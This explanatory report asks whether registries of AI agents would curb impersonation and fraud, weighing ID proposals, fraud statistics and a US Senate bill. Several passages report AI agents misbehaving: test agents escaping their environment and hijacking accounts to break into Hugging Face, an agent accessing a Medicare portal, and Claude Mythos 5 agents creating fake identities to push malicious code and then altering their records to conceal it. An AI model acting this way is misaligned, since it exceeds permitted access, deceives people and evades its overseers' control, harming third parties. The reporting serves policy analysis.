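# Would public registries of AI agents reduce impersonation and fraud?

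## What an AI agent registry is and what an entry proves

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for someone, such as buying goods, writing to people or managing accounts. An AI agent registry is a maintained list of such agents, or of the companies and people that offer or operate them (their providers), with facts about each. Researchers, companies and legislators have been proposing registries since about 2024 because an agent can phone, write to or trade with strangers who have no good way to find out who sent it. With a registry, those strangers might be able to look up who is responsible for the agent. Whether a registry would also reduce impersonation and fraud depends on what an entry proves and to whom.

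Suppose a bank customer gets a message about a suspicious payment. The message, written by an AI agent, names her bank as the sender and asks her to move her savings to a safer account. She wants to know whether the bank sent it.

An agent ID is an identifier attached to an agent or its messages that links to information about the agent and whoever is responsible for it. Here it might be a string of characters at the end of the message. The registry is the list that records what each ID refers to. A public lookup lets anyone search the registry. The customer types the string into a website and sees her bank's name, someone else's name, or no result.

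Any of these can exist without the others. A string at the end of a message proves nothing by itself, because a fraudster can type one too. A registry may also lack a public lookup. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a register of the most advanced AI models that only the government could read, and a separate regime for agents in which identification would be public. Registries also differ in what they list. A US Senate bill, S. 5051, would register the providers of agents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

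Programmers already use the word "registry" in another sense. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five systems that mostly help software find agents to work with. In the simplest design, an agent's operator publishes a small file on its own web domain, listing the agent's name, its basic capabilities and the address where other programs can reach it. A fraudster with a domain could publish the same kind of file, so a directory like this would do little to protect the bank's customer.

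### The proposals of Chan and co-authors

Much of the current thinking about agent IDs goes back to three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers that would show whether an AI agent is taking part in an exchange and, if so, which one. An "agent card" linked to the identifier would list the underlying model and its test results, the tools the agent can use, and the people and companies behind it. The paper leaves open who could see the identifier. For a financial transaction, it mentions any combination of the bank, the other party and the provider of the bank's software interface, so an ordinary customer might not see it.

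*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID with two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string for one "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The attributes are any facts that might help someone reading the ID. The paper tentatively suggests three: a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of past incidents involving the system, and links to the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

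None of the three answers the customer's question. The paper allows for other attributes, including the name of the company that runs the AI system, but that company could well be an AI developer that serves both the bank and the fraudster. She needs the name of the user, but the paper says a user identifier may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, and suggests that perhaps only government authorities should be able to see a user's identity.

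The same paper lists four conditions for trusting an agent's ID: it arrived unaltered, its stated author issued it, it belongs to this agent rather than being a copy of another agent's ID, and the author is trustworthy. Cryptographic signatures and related tools can help with the first three. The paper sets aside the fourth, along with whether the attributes are accurate. These omissions matter a great deal for a registry, because a properly signed ID can still lead to an entry that is false or irrelevant.

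Chan and colleagues also list ways IDs could fail even if developers adopt them. An attacker's agent could pose as somebody else's, and investigators who rely too heavily on IDs might then accuse an innocent user. Owners could lend their IDs. People could ignore IDs, as internet users sometimes ignore signs that a website is untrustworthy, or misread what they find. Entries could also become outdated. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card from the original launch. People who run agents on their own hardware have no provider to issue an ID. The paper recommends only "limited experimentation", chiefly where agents move money or contact people. Under its proposal, services could slow down agents that have no ID but not block them, so a fraudster could still operate without one.

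*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates two jobs that an agent's ID can support. Identity binding ties the agent to a legally recognised person or company, much as a licence plate and a vehicle registry tie a car to a driver. Certification gives assurance about some property of the agent, such as how it handles sensitive data. The ID can present both. The person's or company's identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action. The paper warns that thieves could steal IDs and that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. It lists whether there should be a registry of agent IDs as an open research question.

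Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the most recent version of the idea, which does include a registry. In this design, which came from a workshop held that August, an agent must register with a third-party registry and name a responsible legal person, its principal. The agent then gets a pseudonymous identifier, which they too compare to a licence plate. Anyone dealing with the agent may ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of a fuller "agent profile", which can include the principal's name. If the bank's customer confirms only that the identifier exists, she learns that somebody registered the agent. To learn whether it was her bank, she has to ask for the principal's name. The design envisages that agents might permit such queries, so a fraudster's agent might refuse.

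### Registration, certification and licensing

People often say "registered" when they mean "approved", but the economist Milton Friedman's chapter on occupational licensure in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) distinguishes registration from certification and licensing. Registration requires people to list their names in an official register before engaging in some activity, and the authorities cannot turn away anyone willing to be listed. Under certification, an agency may certify that a person has certain skills, but people without the certificate may still do the work. In most US states at the time, for example, anybody could be an accountant, but only those who had passed a particular test could put "CPA" after their names. Licensing makes it an offence to practise without first meeting the authority's requirements.

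Carried over to agents, the three levels would tell the bank's customer different things:

| | What the provider must do | What an entry tells her | What a missing entry tells her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Submit its details | Somebody submitted these details | The provider broke the rules, if registration is compulsory |
| Certification | Satisfy an assessor | The agent or provider met a standard when the assessor looked | Very little, since the uncertified may operate |
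| Licensing | Satisfy an authority before operating | The agent or provider met the legal standard | The agent is operating illegally |

Even a licence would not show that a bank sent the agent claiming to represent it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses a digital counterpart of occupational licensing, with specialised training requirements for agents that work in fields such as law or finance. Such rules concern competence and safe behaviour, and a fraudster's agent may also be competent.

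Official usage is looser than Friedman's. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) warns that many US occupations with "certified" in their titles are actually licensed, because nobody may offer certain services without the certificate. Proposals for agents use "registration" just as loosely. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* (2026) describes three tiers. Basic registration assigns a unique identifier, standard registration adds defined attributes and legal protections, and full registration requires a surety bond (a guarantor's promise to pay if the registered party defaults) and a contract for resolving disputes. A customer who sees the words "registered agent" therefore can't tell whether the agent has only an identifier or is backed by a bond that could compensate them.

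Friedman gives a reason to hesitate before demanding the strictest level everywhere. He argues that members of a trade push for registration to become certification and for certification to become licensing, then use the rules to keep out competitors. He saw even plain registration as a step towards a system in which everyone must carry an identity card.

### What it takes to stop a fraud

If a fraudster did send the message, four conditions must hold for a registry to stop the customer from losing her savings.

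1. A correct entry exists to compare the agent with. The bank must have registered its agents and kept the entries up to date. Otherwise a search that finds nothing could mean a fraud or a slow compliance department.
2. Someone checks. That could be the customer, or it could be an intermediary, meaning a platform, payment company, phone network or website operator that stands between her and the agent and can block it. In the design of Hadfield and colleagues checking is optional, so it may not happen.
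3. The check reveals the mismatch. If the fraudster has copied an ID from one of the bank's real agents, a simple lookup returns the bank's name and makes the message more convincing. If the message has no ID, there is nothing to look up, and the customer has to know that her bank's agents always carry one.
4. Someone acts on the result. The customer must keep her money where it is, or an intermediary must block the message or the payment.

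A registry's chance of stopping a fraud is the product of the probabilities of the four conditions, each calculated assuming the earlier ones hold. If each probability were 80 percent, to take an invented figure, the registry would stop about 41 percent of the frauds it was meant to stop. If only 5 percent of people checked the registry, it could stop no more than 5 percent of those frauds, however good its entries were.

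The law could require people to check an agent's registration and act on the result. Hadfield argues that if everyone who deals with an agent has a legal duty to verify its registration, then revoking the registration works as an "off-switch", because the agent quickly loses its economic value. This duty would catch an agent that never registered, provided people refuse to deal with it, but not one that presents a convincing copy of somebody else's valid registration.

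### Preventing a fraud and tracing it afterwards

Friedman's own case for registration as a protection against fraud concerns taxi drivers, who are well placed to rob passengers they pick up at night. He suggests listing the drivers, giving each a number and requiring them to display it in the cab, so that a victim "need only remember the number". The number helps trace the driver after a robbery, and it discourages robbery only because the driver expects to be traced. A cab is a physical object that has to carry the same number all night in front of passengers and police, whereas an agent can send a different identifier with every message.

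Most of the argument for agent IDs concerns tracing fraud after it happens, which is a separate benefit from preventing it. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a hypothetical user whose agent creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls. Each sub-agent gives its ID to a telephone service, which stores it with the record of the call. After victims complain, the police take the IDs to the AI companies, possibly with a warrant, and follow the links from the sub-agents to their parent and then to the user. Chan and colleagues claim only a modest gain, since the police could instead ask internet providers to trace the calls, so IDs might only save time. The scammer could also avoid IDs by using AI companies that don't issue them or by running the agents himself, unless the telephone service refuses to connect agents without IDs.

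In this scenario, only the phone company, the police and the AI companies read the register, so a confidential one would serve them just as well. The bank's customer, by contrast, needs an answer before she pays, either from a register she can search herself or from an intermediary that searches it for her.

Hadfield says the purpose of registering agents is to make courts usable, so that someone with a claim can find out on whom to serve legal papers. Hadfield and colleagues also want to trace harm to a responsible person. They cite a recent cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which investigators eventually traced to OpenAI, and worry that an attacker who covers their tracks would be harder to find. The worry is fair, but such an attacker is also the least likely to register truthfully.

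Finding the responsible party does not settle what they owe. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. *An Economy of AI Agents* adds that few legal regimes hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or control. These gaps probably matter most when an honest company's agent goes wrong. Existing law already covers the person behind a deliberate fraud, but it is difficult to reach that person while there is still money to recover.

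There is little evidence yet on either benefit. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that identity schemes for agents were at an early stage and that it was too early to say whether they would be effective or practical at scale. They named cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering as unsolved problems. Nine months later, Hadfield and colleagues still called efforts to build such infrastructure "early-stage".

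## The impersonation and fraud a registry would have to stop

The message to the bank customer was an imposter scam, a common and expensive kind of fraud. People in the United States reported losing $3.5 billion to these scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer protection agency. Nearly one in three fraud reports concerned an imposter. Some of the costliest scams start as hers did, with a fake security alert in a bank's name and advice to move money to protect it.

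A registry of agents could help with only part of that sum, because it would list companies and their software and could not confirm that a caller is really someone's relative. Scammers posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion, with bank impersonators taking the most, and scammers posing as government agencies took about $920 million. The other $1.6 billion or so went to other kinds of imposters, which the FTC says include romance scammers and callers who pretend to be a relative in trouble.

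It is hard to say how much of this AI is responsible for. The FTC's announcement doesn't give a share. The FBI, which collects complaints about online crime separately, published its first AI figures in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints the FBI received referred to AI, and they accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses. That is about 2 percent of complaints and 4 percent of losses.

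Impersonation accounts for less of the $893 million than one might expect. Investment scams made up $632 million of it, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, which leaves $261 million for all other crimes. The FBI also lists 2025 losses of $3 billion to business email compromise (typically an email that requests a payment in the name of a boss or supplier), $2.1 billion to fake technical and customer support, and $797.9 million to government impersonation. Even if the whole $261 million fell into these three categories, it would be less than 5 percent of their losses. Some investment scams also use a fake celebrity or a fake firm, so the categories overlap.

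The true share is probably higher. The FBI said its AI figures could be too low, and the victim of a well-written email cannot tell what wrote it. The figures may also include some complaints that mention AI only because the bait was a supposed AI trading program. None of them separates frauds that an AI agent carried out from frauds in which a person used AI to clone a voice or polish a letter, so nobody knows how much agent fraud there is for a registry to prevent.

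### Five kinds of deception

In most AI-assisted impersonation, a human criminal uses AI to pose as a person or a firm. In June 2025, somebody used AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, according to a State Department cable obtained by The Washington Post. Scam advertising operates on a larger scale. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, cites a New York Times finding that Meta ran more than 150,000 scam political adverts, involving deepfakes and other misleading content, over seven years and earned more than $49 million from them. An agent registry would do little to protect the targets, because the imposter claims to be a person or a firm, so nobody expects an agent ID or worries when it is missing.

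Other criminals pass off their software as a well-known company's. In May 2026, a repository (a shared folder of code or model files) that falsely carried OpenAI's name trended on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*, published by Daily Security Review, attributes the incident to weak vetting and contrasts such platforms with app stores, which have long reviewed what they distribute. The fake was a download rather than a working agent, but the same trick would work for agents, and some programs already visit websites under the names of well-known companies' agents. A registry is better suited to this problem than to any other, because the real company has a strong reason to register and users could compare the fake with its entry. But the fake repository trended even though Hugging Face already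 shows which account published each one. A check by the platform before publication would probably have helped more than a registry that each user had to remember to consult.

Some AI systems claim to hold a professional licence. In April 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that user-made "therapist" chatbots on Instagram told people they were licensed and gave invented licence numbers when asked for credentials. That August the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into Meta and the chatbot company Character.AI over chatbots presented as mental health services. US states already keep searchable public registers of licensed therapists, which could expose such a claim, but it is a lot to expect somebody in distress to check one in the middle of a conversation. An additional registry of AI agents would help only if its entries recorded that the chatbot held no licence, or if the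 platform used them to block the claim.

A provider can also register truthfully and then cheat its users. The United States had no official register of agents in 2025, so the available cases are close rather than exact. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, a company that sold software for holding sales calls, alleging that it deceived small businesses about what they would earn and whether they could get refunds. Air AI could easily have filled in a registration form. The FTC also took action in 2025 against MediaAlpha over what the agency describes as a government imposter scheme to sell health insurance. MediaAlpha's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so its directors and accounts were already public. Customers in cases like these can already find out who they are dealing with, and a registry entry may make things worse through false assurance, which is the extra trust people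 give a registered party because they think registration proves more than it does.

The last possibility is that a legitimate agent deceives or harms people without anyone telling it to. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a mild case that came to light in August 2026. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class, and the assistant cancelled a stranger's place. This was overreach rather than deception, and the gym presumably knew whose account had made the change. Three worse incidents came to light that summer and autumn, all involving agents that major AI organisations were running for research or testing.

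Legislators have used these incidents to argue for identifying agents. Senator Mark Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face when he introduced S. 5051, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, the sponsor of a later House bill, said the bill would help companies identify agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". None of the three incidents was a fraud for money, so we can learn little from them about the losses in the FTC's figures, but they are good tests of whether a registry helps with tracing.

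### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, including an internal prototype it did not intend to release. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, apparently looking for material to help them complete the test. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of an investigation by the research organisation METR.

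Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI states in its technical report that it detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face, connected the two events on 20 July and made the matter public on 21 July. But people familiar with the investigation told iTnews, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

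A registry entry would not have prevented the attack. Proposals to register deployed agents would not normally cover a prototype inside a company's own laboratory. The agents also used login details belonging to real Hugging Face users, and CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had been hijacking user accounts there since May. Checking those accounts would have identified innocent people, one of the failures Chan and colleagues had warned about.

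A registry might have made tracing a little faster. If it had listed the companies that run such agents, with a contact at each, Hugging Face could have asked them all at once, and an enquiry might have prompted OpenAI to search its records before 19 July. This could have saved at most about a week, the time between the end of the intrusion and the day OpenAI made the connection. But there are so few leading AI developers that Hugging Face could have written to them without a registry.

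### The Medicare portal

OpenAI also ran the agent that entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public product, and it had been asked to research medical spending. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

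The delays were much longer this time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs them from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
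| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public a few days later and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

A registry probably would have changed little. The agent was not pretending to be anyone else's. If the portal had admitted only registered agents, a registered OpenAI agent would still have got in. An agent ID in the portal's logs would have pointed to OpenAI, but only if someone had checked, and Services Australia appears to have learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's email. The avoidable delay came after OpenAI knew about the intrusion. OpenAI took four weeks to write to the agency, and the news took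 another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A legal deadline for reporting such incidents, and a proper address to report them to, would have saved more time than a registry entry for the agent.

### The fake accounts of Claude Mythos 5

The third incident involved outright deception. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, was testing how well seven AI models could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those were among the 43 runs of the company's model Claude Mythos 5.

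In the worst of these cases, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says several cases came close to causing harm.

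AISI discovered the behaviour through its own security monitoring. The behaviour began on 25 July, an alert went off on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI then told GitHub and the affected users, and published its report on 4 August.

A registry would not have helped the maintainer, who saw what looked like several people with opinions about a piece of code, because an agent posing as a human does not display an agent ID. GitHub could in principle require every account to prove that it belongs to a person or a registered agent, but that would be a much bigger step than creating a registry and would take away human programmers' anonymity. AISI could identify its own agent without a registry. The maintainer and GitHub might have learned the truth a few days sooner from an ID attached to the accounts, if it named AISI. An entry naming only Anthropic would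 have led them to the company that made the model but wasn't running the agent.

Certification might have done better than a bare entry, but the follow-up research suggests it would be difficult. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. An assessor who certified agents based on their answers would therefore have passed some that went on to attack.

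In all three incidents, the organisation running the agent used its own records to link the incident to the agent. Anthropic also used its own records to find four break-ins by Claude models into outside organisations' systems during other tests, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of past tests. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. Good logs and a duty to search them seem to matter more for this kind of incident than a public registry. A registry becomes useful when the victim already knows that an agent was involved and the agent has left a genuine identifier.

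### How each deception fares against the four conditions

Of the five deceptions, software posing as a company's agent comes closest to meeting all four conditions for a registry to stop it. Criminals using AI to pose as a bank probably cost consumers the most, but a registry would usually fail to stop them because nobody thinks to check it.

| Deception | Is there a correct entry? | Does someone check? | Does the check reveal the mismatch? | Can someone act in time? |
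|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to pose as a person or firm | For a firm, if it registers its agents; for a private person, no | Unlikely, since the victim expects no agent ID | Only if she knows that genuine messages carry one | Yes: she or her bank can stop the payment |
| Software poses as a well-known company's agent | Probably | A platform could check all software; users may not | Yes, unless the software presents a copied ID | Yes: the platform can block it |
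| A legitimate agent deceives on its own | Probably for a released agent; probably not for one under test | Not if the agent passes as human | No, because the entry is true | Only once its operator notices |
| An AI system claims a professional licence | Yes, in the profession's own register | Only if the client or the platform searches | Yes for an invented number; a real professional's number could pass | Yes: the client can leave or the platform can remove the chatbot |
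| A registered provider cheats its users | Yes | Possibly | No, because the provider is who it claims to be | Usually only after complaints, when a regulator can remove it |

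## The proposed US register of agent providers

The main proposal in the US Congress for registering AI agents is a competition bill, the AI AGENT Act, whose official title begins "to promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. It would require large online platforms to let customers use an agent of their choice to shop, post or change settings. Before the agent could use this access, its provider would have to register with the FTC. The registry would therefore mainly control which providers' agents can access the platforms.

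The Congressional Record (2026) lists Warner as the bill's only sponsor and shows that it went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Davis Wright Tremaine described it as still pending there in July. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to reintroduce it.

The clauses discussed here come from the June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). The introduced version, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), is also 25 pages long and cites the same statutes. Warner's office described the registry in July much as it had in June. The registration rules have probably changed little, but details may differ.

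### One provider's path through the draft

The draft would call a start-up's travel-booking agent a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on their behalf, within limits and with permission the user can withdraw. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

Each large platform would have to maintain an interface for agents, and the start-up would have to register before its agent could use it. The draft does not list what the start-up must submit, not even a legal name or an address, though the FTC would presumably ask for both. The FTC could also let providers register by self-attestation, in which case the start-up might only have to declare that it protects its users' data and follows their instructions.

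The FTC, or a certification body it recognises, must evaluate the registration within 180 days of the submission. The draft does not specify what the evaluation covers, or what happens if the provider fails it or the FTC is late. It also does not require the start-up to wait for the result. Registering is the stated condition for access, so on the most natural reading the agent could work for up to six months before anyone examined it. Warner's office may have intended something stricter, because its commentary, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, describes certification bodies as helping to "accelerate pre-vetting". The FTC could write rules that require a check before access, but the draft does not oblige it to.

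The evaluation workload could be heavy. The draft's definition of a provider includes anyone who runs an agent purely for their own use, so a hobbyist with a home-made shopping agent would have to register too. If, hypothetically, 10,000 providers registered in the first week, meeting the deadline would require nearly 80 evaluations every working day. Certification bodies could do some of the evaluations.

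The start-up could also seek an optional certificate from one of these bodies. To be recognised, a body must publish standards at least as strict as the duties in the Act and periodically assess agents against them. A certificate creates a "rebuttable presumption" that the start-up is complying with those duties, which means the FTC assumes it has complied unless evidence shows otherwise. If a user complained that the agent sent her to a worse hotel because the hotel paid a commission, the certificate would count in the start-up's favour, but payment records and the agent's logs could still prove her right. The presumption may not change many outcomes, because the FTC would normally have to prove a violation anyway.

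The certifiers must be independent, but only in a limited sense. The FTC could not recognise a body that a single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. A body would still qualify if all its revenue came from companies it assessed, for example a tenth from each of ten providers.

If the start-up breaks its duties, the FTC can remove it from the registry. The draft is unclear about how bad the start-up's conduct has to be. One clause covers any provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, while another attributes violations to the provider when there is a "pattern or practice" of them. The draft doesn't list giving false details at registration as a ground for removal, although knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime. It also doesn't require the FTC to announce removals, and it doesn't prevent the people behind a removed provider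 from registering a new company. The FTC's rules could fill both of these last two gaps.

### Whether the public could search it

CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes a list of providers that people can use to "establish human ownership" of agents. The draft bill does not require the public lookup this description suggests. It obliges providers to register with the FTC but has no clause requiring the FTC to publish their names.

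Elsewhere, the draft does require the FTC to publish the security standards that platforms set for agents. The public must also be able to read platforms' reports on agents they have refused under those standards, with personal and commercially sensitive details removed. A summary of Warner's wider legislative package, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), promises a "public registry" of the most advanced AI models under a different bill, but does not call the registry of agents "public". The FTC might still choose to publish its list, but the public couldn't count on it.

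Instead, the draft provides for checks by software. It would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to find or write technical standards for several tasks, including verifying an agent's "identity and registration status". A platform's computers could then automatically confirm within moments that an agent belongs to a registered provider. The check would benefit the platform, and customers would not see it or have to do anything.

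The commentary from Warner's office refers to agents registered with the FTC, but the draft requires only their providers to register, so a single entry could cover one agent or a thousand. Someone who looked up a provider on a public list would learn that it was registered, but not whether the agent contacting them was really one of its agents.

### What "trusted" would mean

Warner's office has consistently called the agents in the registry "trusted", a stronger word than "registered". Its one-page summary of the draft, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", and its July press release, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), describes one "for trusted AI agents".

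If the FTC allows self-attestation, nobody will have verified a provider's promises when it enters the registry. The later evaluation might justify some trust, depending on what the FTC examines, and a certificate would show that an assessor had tested the agent against published standards. But a provider that had only submitted a form would have the same registered status as one that had passed an independent assessment, so calling both trusted could give false assurance.

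Warner's office says in its commentary that registration would guard against "malicious apps masquerading as user-empowering software", such as This Is Your Digital Life, a personality quiz that collected data on Facebook users and their friends. The data ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But Facebook knew who had developed the quiz and had given it access to the data. The scandal was about where the data went afterwards. The developer could have registered under his own name and attested that he would handle the data properly. The ban on sharing users' data for other purposes, backed by fines, would have been more relevant than the registry entry.

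### Platforms as gatekeepers

The registry relies on platforms to enforce it. They may refuse any agent whose provider has not registered, and they could check every agent that asks to use the interface, so the system would not depend on customers to look anything up. Platforms would probably want to check, because a large shop has good reasons to keep out unidentified software and may also welcome a reason to exclude a rival's shopping agent. This design largely meets two of the four conditions for stopping a fraud, that someone checks and that someone acts on the result, at least for agents that use the interface.

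Refusal is optional, however. If a platform admitted an unregistered provider's agent, the provider would be breaking the rules but the platform would not.

Registration also entitles a provider's agents to access platforms on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". A platform needs a reason to exclude a registered provider's agent. One listed reason is that the agent "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", so a single fraud would not be enough under that clause. The platform could instead refuse the agent for failing its security standards. It would then have to report the refusal to the FTC, explain it to the provider and give the provider time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days in the draft), but it could keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider could appeal, and the FTC could restore access if it found the refusal arbitrary or unsupported.

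These protections make sense for a start-up that competes with Amazon's own assistant, but a fraudster with a registered company would also get them. Davis Wright Tremaine also warns that compulsory access might give attackers more ways into a platform.

The draft's other safeguard is that the user must authorise the agent. The FTC would write rules to make each access request verifiable and to let users withdraw permission easily, and the agent could never do more on a platform than its user could. This would help against one kind of impersonation, in which software falsely claims to act for a customer, because a shop could ask for proof that the account holder had sent the agent. The proof would help less if a thief had already taken over the account, since the thief could presumably authorise an agent as easily as the owner could.

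### Frauds outside its reach

The customer who got a message in her bank's name would gain almost nothing from this registry. It covers agents that represent users in dealings with large platforms, whereas her bank's agent represents the bank in dealings with her. The bank would not normally have to register that agent, so she could not conclude anything from a missing entry. The bank may have to register an agent that manages its account on a large messaging platform, because there the bank is a user. The fraudster could still reach her by phone, text or email, where no platform would check for registered agents.

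The bill also overlooks a common kind of agent. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not address agents that control the user's own browser and appear to the platform to be the user. The bill assumes that agents will connect through a separate interface, where the platform can check them and revoke their access. Honest providers have some reason to use that interface, because the law would guarantee them access through it, but fraudsters have a strong reason to use the browser instead. The Act's duties might still apply to an agent in the browser, since the definition of a custodial user agent does not mention the interface, but the platform would have no registration to check. Checking registrations at a separate interface would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face either, because they exploited vulnerabilities in its systems.

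Most websites fall below the threshold of 50 million US customers. A regional bank, a hospital or a specialist shop would not have to build an interface for agents, and providers would not have to register before sending agents to its website. Criminals turned away by the large platforms could move to smaller sites, which usually have fewer security staff.

Even on a large platform, the delay before evaluation would leave plenty of time for fraud. A scam like the message to the bank's customer can succeed within an afternoon. A fraudster could register a shell company by self-attestation, deploy its agent the same week and abandon the company months before the evaluation was due.

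The FTC could narrow this gap under the draft as written, which lets it set special terms, including tighter limits on access, where privacy, financial security or personal safety is at stake. For example, it could let self-attested agents compare prices but not move money until they passed an evaluation. This would also slow down honest start-ups, which the bill aims to help compete.

### The case for the bill and its critics

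The bill's supporters care most about whom an agent works for. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers University law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) writes that a shopper could send her own agent to buy things on Amazon, and that if she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to act in her interests rather than the company's. Goodman compares this with the rules that let people keep their phone number when they change networks, which increased competition between mobile companies.

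Under the duty of loyalty, an agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or act against the user's directions and reasonable expectations. It may not sell the user's data or use it for advertising. It may hand its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent would then owe the user the same duties. No contract or terms of service can waive these duties. When the FTC sets a fine, it must count each affected user as a separate violation.

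These duties address providers that register truthfully and then cheat their users, which a list of names cannot prevent. The FTC can already act against deceptive companies, but the proposal would give it specific rules to enforce and the power to cut a provider off from every platform that checks the registry. The duties would probably help consumers more than the registry itself.

Agents must also keep real-time records of what they do for a user, which could help to establish what happened in a suspicious purchase. Under the draft, users can get these records on request, except any they have told the agent to delete. This exception is sensible for ordinary customers' privacy, but a user who commits fraud could have the agent's records deleted, and investigators would then have to rely on the platform's own records.

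Goodman doubts that the technology is ready. Agents cannot yet reliably explain why they acted, and when several agents interact it can be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the one responsible. But Goodman argues that a government with enough expertise can push companies to develop better auditing methods. The problem is also smaller for tracing fraud, because the draft calls for records of an agent's actions, not its reasons. A log showing that an agent sent $5,000 to a particular account is useful even if nobody can explain why it did so.

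Loyalty is also hard to judge. Shoppers care about price, quality, status and ethics, and an agent often has to guess how much each matters to them. Goodman observes that an honest wrong guess may be hard to distinguish from favouritism towards the agent's own provider. The draft's standard, the care that an "ordinarily prudent person" would take, will not settle whether the agent should have picked the cheaper shoes or the more durable ones. Deliberate fraud should be easier to recognise, because few people would reasonably expect their agent to empty their savings account.

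Goodman's most serious objection is that the bill, especially its registration requirement, may assume a more independent FTC than now exists. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. A politically motivated FTC could deregister a company that had displeased the White House, and every large platform could then refuse that company's agents. The certification bodies offer limited protection, because the FTC chooses which ones to recognise and a certificate creates only a presumption. Courts could review a deregistration, but a start-up might run out of money before they ruled.

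### Who bears the loss

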